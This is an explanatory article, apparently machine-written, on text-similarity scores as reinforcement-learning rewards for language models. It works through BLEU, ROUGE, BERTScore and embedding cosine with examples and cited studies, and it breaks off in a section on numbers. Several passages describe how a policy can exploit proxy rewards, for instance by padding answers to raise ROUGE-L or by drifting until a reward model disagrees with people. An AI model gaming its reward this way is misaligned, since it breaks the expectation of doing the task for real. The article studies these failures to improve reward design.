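# Text-similarity scores as rewards for training language models, and how well they stand in for human preference

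## How a similarity score can take a human rater's place

When a language model is trained with text-similarity rewards, a formula can score its answers in place of a human judge. The model writes an answer, and a program compares it with a *reference answer*, which is a text written by a person or a stronger model and treated as a good response to the same prompt. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers closer to the reference become more likely. Researchers in machine translation and summarization used this method in the mid-2010s. Attention later shifted to rewards learned from human choices, but in 2025 researchers returned to similarity rewards to train models to follow general instructions.

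People want such a model to produce text they would choose over the alternatives. Similarity to a reference is only a *proxy* for that, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The central problem is therefore the score's validity, that is, when a higher score means that people prefer the text.

### The pipeline that starts with people

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model, called the *policy*, learns from rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already contained the main parts of RLHF. Labelers picked the best of four responses, and a second model learned to predict their picks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied a larger version to summaries of Reddit posts, in three steps.

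First, labelers read a post and two summaries of it, and choose the better summary. The summaries come from several models and from the human-written originals. The released dataset has 64,832 of these comparisons.

Second, the researchers fit a *preference reward model*: a neural network that reads a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. If people chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the pairwise logistic loss is

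$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives a 50% chance that people choose $y_w$, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of $y_w$ relative to the other score. The formula uses only the gap, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

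Third, the policy generates summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring ones. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Most of the expense is human labor. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, plus a good deal of researcher time to instruct labelers and check their work. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization, still need comparisons but skip the second step, updating the policy directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

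### Swapping the rater for a reference

A *similarity scorer* removes the first two steps and leaves the third unchanged. It replaces $r_\theta(x,y)$ with a function $s(y,y^*)$ that measures how close the output $y$ is to the reference answer $y^*$. The function may count shared word sequences, as BLEU and ROUGE do, or compare numerical representations of meaning, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026).

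Replacing a human rater with a similarity score requires a reference answer $y^*$ for every training prompt, because the scorer compares the model's answer with $y^*$. A preference reward model needs no reference, so it can score an answer to any prompt, including one that nobody has answered well. Only training requires references, and the finished policy answers new prompts without them.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the best-known recent case for using a similarity score as the reward in *BLEUBERI*. They trained models to follow instructions with BLEU as the only reward, and they report that BLEU can score outputs up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters. That figure is for a fast BLEU implementation, which takes 0.0008 seconds per example, compared with 0.0393 for the reward model. The implementation they used in training took 0.0048 seconds, about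 eight times faster than the reward model. *RL4F* (2023), which trained a model to write feedback on another model's outputs, had earlier used ROUGE as a reward partly because it is quick enough to compute during training.

The faster scoring saves little of the total compute. The main runs in *BLEUBERI* used 5,000 prompts with eight answers each, or 40,000 answers to score. At the single-example timings, scoring them would take about 26 minutes with the reward model and about half a minute with the fast BLEU, while the whole project used 1,357 GPU hours. Not having to gather preferences and train a reward model on them saves more, but this advantage shrinks when a good reward model is free to download, as the 8-billion-parameter one was. Similarity rewards are therefore most useful where no suitable reward model exists.

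Chang and colleagues concede that for complex, open-ended tasks a good reference can cost more than a preference judgment, and that many instructions, such as a request for a story, have no single right answer. Stronger language models can now supply references cheaply. For a pool of 50,000 prompts, a full set of references cost the team $23 from DeepSeek-V3 and $237 from Claude, and four sets from different models cost about $352 in total. Such references still depend on human judgment indirectly, through whatever made the stronger model's answers good, and the policy can inherit that model's habits along with its quality.

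### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the recent work uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

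Every token (word or word fragment) in the answer receives the same advantage. The update makes these tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability too far in one step.

If four answers to one prompt have similarity scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.24, the scores have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.054.

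| Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.93 |
| 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.56 |
| 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| 0.24 | +0.09 | +1.67 |

GRPO judges each answer against the average score of its group, not against a fixed standard. It therefore strongly reinforces the fourth answer, although 0.24 may be a mediocre score in absolute terms, and slightly discourages the third, although that answer scored higher than two others.

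The advantages stay the same if a constant is added to all four rewards, because the mean shifts by the same amount, or if all four are multiplied by a positive number, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. Scores of 0.810, 0.812, 0.814 and 0.824 therefore yield the same advantages as the scores in the table. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves that this holds even when each group has its own constant and multiplier.

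A similarity scorer whose values all fall in a narrow band can still train a policy, because only the order and relative spacing of scores within a group matter. But dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies noise. If four answers are equally good and their scores differ in the third decimal place because of incidental wording, GRPO reinforces those differences as strongly as it would a real difference in quality. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) documents this effect in language-model agents, where a tiny auxiliary reward produced full-sized advantages once the other rewards in the group were equal.

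Exact ties are harmless because working implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so a group with identical rewards contributes no advantage signal, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes. That constant also makes the invariance very slightly inexact. A bigger exception arises when the reward is a sum of several scores. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that rescaling only one of them changes the advantages, so anyone who adds a word-overlap score to a meaning score has to consider their relative scales.

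### Holding the policy near its starting point

Nearly any reward has outputs that score well for bad reasons, and a policy under long training tends to find them. The standard restraint is a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted it from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}.$$

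Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the output, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the model before reinforcement learning. The term penalizes outputs that have become far more likely than they were, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the term keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. BLEU isn't trained, but the second reason still applies loosely, because word overlap may be a fair measure of ordinary, fluent answers and a poor measure of strange text.

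GRPO in its original form puts the KL penalty in the training loss rather than the reward, which keeps the advantage calculation simple. Some recent recipes drop the penalty, including *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to encourage exploration in mathematical problem solving. Dropping it seems easier to defend when the reward checks a final answer than when it measures text similarity.

### Best-of-N, imitation and model judges

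A scorer can also select outputs without any training. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model writes $N$ answers and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring one. With a similarity scorer, this makes little sense as a product, since anyone who has the reference could use it instead. It is useful as an experiment, though, because raising $N$ selects more strongly for high scores, and raters can then judge whether the selected texts improve. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models this way.

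*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is a simpler way to use the reference answers. It trains the model to predict each word of a reference from the reference's earlier words. Because it needs the same data as a similarity reward, it is the natural baseline for comparison. Stiennon and colleagues object that the SFT objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. A similarity reward instead grades whole answers that the model wrote itself, so wording that differs from the reference can still earn credit if it scores well. Whether that is an improvement depends on the scorer, because a crude one may also fail to distinguish an invented fact from a synonym.

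Where references are scarce, a third option is an *LLM judge*, a large language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one for long reports, which often have no reliable references. The judge compares the answers in each group over repeated tournaments, and the results are converted into rewards. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* that such judging is costly, since GRPO needs several answers assessed for every prompt. Both Li and colleagues and the *BLEUBERI* team also rely on judges to evaluate their trained models on benchmarks. These judgements are still a stand-in for human preference, and Li and colleagues warn that judges favour longer answers.

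### Two things called a critic

Some papers call the scorer a "critic", a word that has an older, different meaning in reinforcement learning. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), the critic is a scorer, a language model that compares an output with the expected answer and returns true or false. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) use the older meaning in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*. They trained a translation model, the actor, with BLEU as the reward. Their critic was another neural network, which estimated the translation's expected final BLEU score for each possible next word.

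When Shao and colleagues write that GRPO does without a critic, they mean the network that forecasts rewards, which in PPO is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average score, but it still needs something to grade the answers. Calling the grader a *scorer* and the forecaster a *value network* is clearer than calling either one a critic.

### Proxies on both sides

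Preference reward models, like similarity scores, are proxies for human preference. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, made by particular labelers on particular kinds of text. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized a policy against one of their reward models, its summaries improved at first, then got worse as optimization continued, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

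Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job. Both judge the quality of generated text, and the early rewards for text generation were evaluation metrics based on word overlap. Yet the two research communities work largely separately. In Gehrmann's analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations were from one field to the other.

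To show what each side misses, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. It picked the better translation 86% of the time from English into Chinese and 68% from English into German, compared with 80% and 61% for GPT-4o. It did much worse into English, scoring 59% from both languages compared with GPT-4o's 71% and 77%. CometKiwi is a trained network that works without a reference translation, so the result doesn't directly support BLEU. But it suggests that whether a scorer is called a metric or a reward model is a poor guide to how well it matches human preferences.

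Gehrmann stops short of recommending that the fields merge, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score's agreement with human raters can also change before anyone optimizes for the score. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched labelers' choices somewhat better than chance on summaries from their supervised models, but only at about chance level on summaries from their better, feedback-trained model.

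The score's validity depends on whether it agrees with people on ordinary outputs and whether it still agrees with them after a model has been trained to raise it. Researchers can check the first using existing comparisons, by counting how often the higher-scoring text is the one people chose. Checking the second requires a training run and new human ratings.

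## Word-overlap scorers: BLEU and ROUGE

Some of a scorer's disagreements with people follow from its formula, so a worked example can reveal them without any human preference data. This is easiest with *lexical scorers*, which count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer. The best known are BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, developed for summarization.

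Suppose the reference answer is "the drug reduced deaths in the trial", and a model has written two outputs:

- Output A: "the drug increased deaths in the trial"
- Output B: "fewer patients died when given the medicine"

Output B is a faithful paraphrase, and output A reverses the finding. Both lexical scorers rank A far above B.

### Computing BLEU

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, it measures *precision*, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to exploit. The output "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect unigram (single-word) precision of 7/7, because "the" occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore *clips* the counts, so an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference has "the" twice, which brings the precision down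 to 2/7. For an output $y$ and a reference $y^*$, the clipped precision is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_y(g),\ \text{count}_{y^*}(g)\big)}{\sum_g \text{count}_y(g)},$$

where $g$ runs over the distinct n-grams of length $n$ in the output.

Precision has no term for what an output leaves out, so a single correct word would score perfectly on unigrams. BLEU deals with this through a *brevity penalty* (BP), which depends on the output's length $c$ and the reference's length $r$:

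$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r.\end{cases}$$

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, call this penalty a "recall on length". They explain that BLEU mixes several n-gram lengths because, in their data, short n-grams better predicted human ratings of adequacy (whether a translation carries the right content), while long ones better predicted ratings of fluency.

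The counts for output A are as follows.

| Length | N-grams in A | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 6 (all but "increased") | 0.857 |
| 2 words | 6 | 4 ("the drug", "deaths in", "in the", "the trial") | 0.667 |
| 3 words | 5 | 2 ("deaths in the", "in the trial") | 0.400 |
| 4 words | 4 | 1 ("deaths in the trial") | 0.250 |

The product of the four precisions is about 0.057, and its fourth root is 0.49. The output and the reference both have seven words, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU is 0.49.

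Output B shares only the word "the" with the reference. Its unigram precision is 1/7 and the other three precisions are zero. Since BLEU multiplies the four together, the score is 0.

### Computing ROUGE

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) proposed a family of scores for summaries. ROUGE-N counts the same clipped matches as BLEU but divides them by the number of n-grams in the reference, so it measures *recall*, or how much of the reference the output contains. Output A scores 6/7 on ROUGE-1 and 4/6 on ROUGE-2, while Output B scores 1/7 and 0.

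ROUGE-L drops the fixed n-gram length and uses the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For output A this is "the drug deaths in the trial", six words long. If the reference has $m$ words and the output has $n$, then

$$R=\frac{\text{LCS}}{m},\qquad P=\frac{\text{LCS}}{n},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,\text{LCS}}{m+n}.$$

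Output A scores 12/14, or 0.86, and output B scores 2/14, or 0.14. Lin's formula also includes a weight for recall relative to precision. The summarization contests of the time set it so high that only recall counted, while F1 weights the two equally. "ROUGE-L" scores from two papers may therefore measure different things.

Lin argued that ROUGE-L captures sentence structure better than ROUGE-2 does. With the reference "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-2 gives equal scores to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. But this advantage depends on the change in meaning also changing the word order. Output A reverses the meaning of the drug sentence by replacing one word, without moving any of the others.

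METEOR and CIDEr are later lexical scorers. METEOR also matches word stems and synonyms, and it gives recall more weight than precision. CIDEr, developed for image captions, gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the dataset.

### True sentences that score below a false one

BLEU and ROUGE treat every mismatched word alike. "The drug lowered deaths in the trial" means the same as the reference, and output A contradicts it, yet both score 0.49 on BLEU and 0.86 on ROUGE. A thorough paraphrase like output B scores much lower than either.

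Two more outputs are true but differ in length from the reference. Output C, "the drug reduced deaths", is shorter. Output D, "the drug reduced deaths in the trial but caused severe headaches", is longer and mentions a real side effect that the reference leaves out.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| B: paraphrase | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
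| C: true but short | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| D: true, with an added fact | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Output C scores lower than the false sentence on all three measures, although all its words come from the reference in the right order. Its four precisions are perfect, and the brevity penalty alone lowers its BLEU to 0.47. Output D scores higher than the false sentence on BLEU and recall but lower on ROUGE-L F1, because its four extra words reduce its precision. None of these measures can give credit for correct content that the reference lacks, though in some cases, as with recall, adding it doesn't lower the score.

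### The pressure each formula puts on length

When the score is used as a reward, the policy learns to write at whatever length scores highest. If the score is pure recall, extra words can never lower it, and an output that included every word in the dictionary often enough would get a perfect ROUGE-1 score. The early summarization contests controlled this with a strict length limit, but a policy in training has no such limit unless the researchers set one.

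BLEU favors outputs close to the reference's length. Its brevity penalty lowers the score by 22% for an output at 80% of that length and by 63% for one at half the length. The penalty doesn't apply to outputs longer than the reference, but extra text generally raises the score only if its n-grams match at a higher rate than those already there.

Padding an answer can raise its F1, because added words increase the score whenever the fraction of them that extends the common subsequence is more than half the current F1. At a score of 0.86, more than 43% of the new words must match. At 0.20, just over 10% is enough, and common words such as "the" and "of" can supply many of those matches. Long, open-ended answers usually have low scores, so they are the easiest to raise by padding.

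### Answers that score well without answering

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested ROUGE-L on this kind of text. Their questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people give paragraph-length answers to questions such as why almost all boats are white. They had built a system that topped the public leaderboard and wanted to know what its score meant.

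They compared it with two trivial strategies. One copied the question five times, and the other returned a random answer to an unrelated training question. They also scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers. The table gives the results on the validation questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, along with scores for two earlier systems that retrieve documents before writing.

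| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG (earlier system) | 16.1 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR (earlier system) | 18.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Copying the question outscored both earlier systems because good answers tend to repeat the question's names and nouns. But on the separate test questions, copying scored 16.9, between the two systems.

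The human answers scored lower than the new system's, so the team asked volunteers to compare the two. In 203 ratings, the volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, with the rest ties. The raters were mostly computer science graduate students who often did not know the subject, which makes them weak judges of technical accuracy, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly five to one.

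Length contributed to the system's score. When Krishna and colleagues cut its answers to the first tenth, about 18 tokens, ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating that first tenth until the answer was back to full length raised the score only to 18.2, so the gain from length came mostly from new text. This fits how F1 is calculated, since a score near 0.24 rises if more than about one in eight of the added words extends the match.

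The score for human answers is a stronger warning against using the metric as a reward than the scores for the two trivial strategies. The reward would not push a policy that already scores 24 toward copying questions, which scores 20. But it also would not push the policy toward the human answers, which score 21 even though people clearly prefer them. In the metric's favor, Reddit users can read the existing answers before writing their own and may deliberately say something different, which lowers the overlap between human answers.

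### Scoring one answer at a time

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets. It adds up the matches over all the sentences before computing precision, and it applies the brevity penalty to the total length, so short and long sentences can offset each other. Over hundreds of sentences, at least one four-word sequence is almost certain to match. A reward has to score each answer separately, and a single answer often has no four-word match, which makes its BLEU score zero even if many shorter sequences match.

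Zeros are a particular problem under GRPO because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer scores zero. If only one answer in a group of eight happens to contain a matching four-word sequence, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether its BLEU is 0.02 or 0.40.

*Smoothing* replaces the zero counts with small positive numbers. NLTK, a Python library for language processing, documents several methods. One adds 1 to both the matches and the total. Another gives the first n-gram length without a match a count of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. According to Hugging Face's documentation, SacreBLEU, a widely used BLEU implementation, uses the halving method by default and also offers a fixed floor of 0.1. The choice of method changes the scores of the example outputs considerably.

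| Smoothing | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Repeated halving | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Add one (two-word sequences and longer) | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Chang and colleagues smoothed BLEU to avoid these zeros. Smoothing lets a policy learn from answers with few matches, but the false sentence still scores much higher under every smoothing method. Add-one smoothing also favors short outputs. A four-word output with no match gets a four-gram precision of 1/2, while one with 200 four-grams gets 1/201, and the brevity penalty only partly offsets this.

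The evidence for BLEU's validity is also weakest for scoring single answers. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter judged them by a standard from medicine, where researchers must decide whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's health. Correlations of 0.85 or more were high, those from 0.70 to 0.85 were medium, and those from 0 to 0.70 were low.

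BLEU's correlation with human judgments was mostly medium or high only when it was used to compare whole machine translation systems by their average scores. Correlations were poor for individual translations and for other kinds of text generation, whether BLEU was scoring whole systems or individual texts. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU as a diagnostic tool when developing translation systems, but not for evaluating individual texts or for work outside translation.

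Even within translation the results were unstable. In an annual evaluation campaign, BLEU's correlation with human rankings of English-to-German news translation systems was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Reiter suggests that the correlation depends heavily on the systems, texts and rating procedures a study uses, which makes it hard to predict for a new task. Only one of the papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

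Reiter's search ended in mid-2017, so the review provides little evidence about modern language models. A reward also doesn't need to meet the medical standard. A measurement that replaces a clinical outcome has to be right nearly every time, but a policy learns from thousands of scored answers, so random errors partly cancel out. However, if a formula regularly scores contradictions in familiar wording higher than accurate paraphrases, more training data will not correct that systematic error.

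### Better references

Defenders of lexical rewards can reply that many of these faults come from the references. One remedy is to choose references about as long as the outputs. Chang and colleagues compared references from several language models and found that BLEU tended to agree less with human choices as the length mismatch grew (a correlation of −0.78). References from Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.5 times as long as the outputs and worked worse than Claude's, which were 1.6 times as long. The team suspects that a long reference adds so many unmatched n-grams that they obscure the useful differences.

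The brevity penalty is another explanation. Suppose two outputs of 100 and 120 words have equal precisions. Against a 160-word reference, the longer one scores about 30% higher. Against a 450-word reference, it scores more than twice as high, so with a reference that long, BLEU largely measures length. Chang and colleagues found that neither precision nor the penalty alone agreed well with human preferences, so removing the penalty would not solve the problem.

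The other remedy is to use several references for each prompt. BLEU then clips each n-gram at its highest count in any single reference and uses the length of the reference closest in length to the output. An n-gram therefore earns no extra credit for appearing in several references. In an example from *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in MT Research*, "to Miami" occurs in all four references, but a translation gets credit for it only once. ROUGE usually compares the output with each reference separately and keeps the best score. Combining phrases from different references can therefore raise an output's BLEU score, but a high ROUGE score usually depends on resembling a single reference.

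The benefit of a second reference depends on its wording. If the second reference is "fewer patients who took the drug died", output B's ROUGE-L rises from 0.14 to 0.43, but its unsmoothed BLEU is still 0. If it is "fewer patients died when given the drug", output B's BLEU rises to 0.81, above output A's 0.49, and both outputs score 0.86 on ROUGE-L. Output A's scores do not change in either case, but under GRPO its advantage can shrink or turn negative once B outscores it.

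Having many references does not guarantee that a word-overlap score will agree with human preference. The Reddit questions had about 12 human answers each, and ROUGE-L still failed on them. Those answers differed widely in content as well as wording. Chang and colleagues instead used references from language models, and found that BLEU agreed better with people as they added more references, up to five.

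Using several references works best when good answers resemble one another more than bad answers do. If a second reference reads "the drug lowered deaths in the trial", an output with that wording scores 1, while one with "increased" in place of "lowered" stays at 0.49. BLEU now separates the synonym from the contradiction, but only because one of the references happened to use the synonym. If the models that write the references make the same mistake, BLEU rewards outputs that repeat it.

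## Scorers that compare meaning: BERTScore and embedding cosine

A word-overlap score can tell a synonym from a contradiction only if a reference contains the synonym. *Semantic scorers* aim to remove this dependence on wording by turning texts into numbers that represent meaning and comparing those numbers. "Lowered" can then earn credit against "reduced" even though the words differ.

### From text to vectors

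A *text embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text. The 24 models that Opitz and Michail tested in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) produce between 384 and 4,096 numbers per text. Training usually moves the vectors of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. The standard measure of closeness is the *cosine* of the angle between two vectors,

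$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

These networks learn largely from the contexts in which words occur, so they handle opposites poorly. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that standard models place "hot" and "cold" close together because both fit in contexts such as "the water is". "Increased" and "reduced" also fit the same contexts.

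### BERTScore: matching token by token

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, keep the precision and recall of the lexical scorers but replace exact matches with cosines. A pretrained network such as BERT gives every token of the output $y$ and the reference $y^*$ its own vector. The vectors are *contextual*, meaning that they depend on the rest of the sentence, so "trial" gets one vector in a text about medicine and another in a text about a court. Each reference token is then paired with its closest output token, and the average of those cosines is the recall. Precision works the same way from the output's side:

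$$R=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i\in y^*}\max_{j\in y}\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j\in y}\max_{i\in y^*}\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Take the reference "drug reduced deaths" and the output "medicine cut deaths sharply", with cosines invented for illustration.

| | medicine | cut | deaths | sharply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **drug** | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
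| **reduced** | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| **deaths** | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The highest values in the three rows are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, so recall is 0.87. The highest values in the four columns are the same three plus 0.50 for "sharply", so precision is 0.78 and F1 is 0.82. ROUGE-1 recall would be 1/3, because only "deaths" matches exactly.

BERTScore matches tokens greedily and has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping rule, so several output tokens can match the same reference token. It can optionally give rare words more weight than common ones.

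Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings of individual translations, where BLEU is weakest. For German into English, the Kendall correlation (which measures how well two rankings agree) was 0.415 for BLEU and 0.550 for BERTScore F1. Ignoring ties, this means BERTScore F1 ordered 78% of pairs as people did, compared with 71% for BLEU. For Chinese into English, the share rose from 59% with BLEU to 63% with BERTScore F1. BERTScore F1 beat BLEU on all seven language pairs into English.

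The best variant of BERTScore (precision, recall or F1) depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues ranked twelve image-captioning systems, recall had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgments, F1 had 0.32, and precision had −0.11. People liked captions that mentioned what the references mentioned, and extra words did little harm. Anyone who uses BERTScore as a reward has to choose a variant before training, and the wrong one could train the policy to improve on something people don't care about.

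### One vector for the whole text

*Embedding cosine* is simpler. A network $f$ turns each whole text into one vector, and the score is

$$s(y,y^*)=\cos\big(f(y),f(y^*)\big).$$

Embedding cosine compares a single vector for each text instead of comparing word by word, so a paraphrase with a different structure can score well even if few of its words have a counterpart in the reference. But it doesn't give separate precision and recall, and one wrong detail in a long answer may have little effect on the score because the vector also represents the rest of the answer.

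In the drug-trial example, the reference was "the drug reduced deaths in the trial", and BLEU and ROUGE gave equal scores to the true sentence with "lowered" and the false one with "increased" (output A). Suppose that in BERTScore the six shared words match at 1, while "lowered" matches "reduced" at 0.95 and "increased" matches it at 0.80. The true sentence would score 0.99 and the false one 0.97. BERTScore would then rank them correctly, but by a margin of only 0.02, because they differ in just one of seven words.

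The faithful paraphrase, "fewer patients died when given the medicine" (output B), would need an average best match above 0.97 to outscore the false sentence (output A). "Medicine" closely matches "drug", but "patients", "when" and "given" have no close match. Even if "increased" and "reduced" had a cosine of 0, output A would still score 0.86. BERTScore should therefore narrow the gap between A and B but still score A higher. With whole-text cosine, the result depends on the encoder, and researchers have tested encoders on many pairs of this kind.

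### Contradictions that outscore paraphrases

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine embedding models on two headlines that people had rated as nearly equivalent: "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Each model scored the first headline's similarity to the second and to its own negation. Eight models scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored the two equally. One model gave the second headline 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

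Over a larger set of sentence pairs, the models did better with close paraphrases, scoring them above the negation 77% of the time. When people had rated a pair as only roughly equivalent, the models scored the negation higher 52% of the time. Those pairs resemble a common situation in training, where one output is mostly right and another directly contradicts the reference.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) made the test more fine-grained by editing one element of a sentence's meaning at a time. They counted how often the altered sentence scored at least as high as a true paraphrase across 29 embedding models.

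| Change to the sentence | Altered version ties or wins |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31% |
| Negation added | 29% |
| Roles swapped ("the snake bites the tiger" reversed) | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 9% |

All 29 models scored lower when the paraphrases were worded more freely. One popular model, bge-base-en-v1.5, had a combined accuracy score of 0.95 when the paraphrases reused most of the original words and 0.69 when they reused fewer.

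Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested whether embeddings lack information about reversed meaning or whether shared wording masks it. Frias wrote faithful and reversed versions of each sentence, both with high and with low word overlap, and measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a random faithful version scores above a random reversed one. With overlap held equal, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the reversals kept most of the words and the faithful versions were full rewrites, as people would naturally write them, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal scored above every faithful version.

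The test sets have only ten pairs per condition, and one person built them, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The distinction still matters for training. A good encoder can favor the true output in a GRPO group if all the outputs share about as many words with the reference, but the true output is likely to lose if it is worded more freely than the others. Semantic scorers were supposed to fix this problem.

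Frias also audited a working system that used cosine to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The system approved all 56 altered instructions, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" at a cosine of 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" and changing a quantity were even harder to detect than adding a negation.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on sentence pairs with swapped words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Its AUC for telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases was 0.69, compared with 0.53 for BLEU and 0.54 for ROUGE-L. Contextual vectors help because swapping the two cities changes their vectors, but many swapped pairs still score high enough to pass as paraphrases.

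### Numbers and long answers

The influence of spelling is easiest to see with numbers, because the right distances are known. Opitz and Michail tested whether models place, for example, "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The average model ordered 68% of these comparisons correctly, and the best 75%. Two widely used models put "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the strings look alike. Opitz and Michail then trained a linear formula to reweight the vectors' dimensions for this task, but average accuracy rose only from 67% to 68%, so better weights wouldn't solve the problem.

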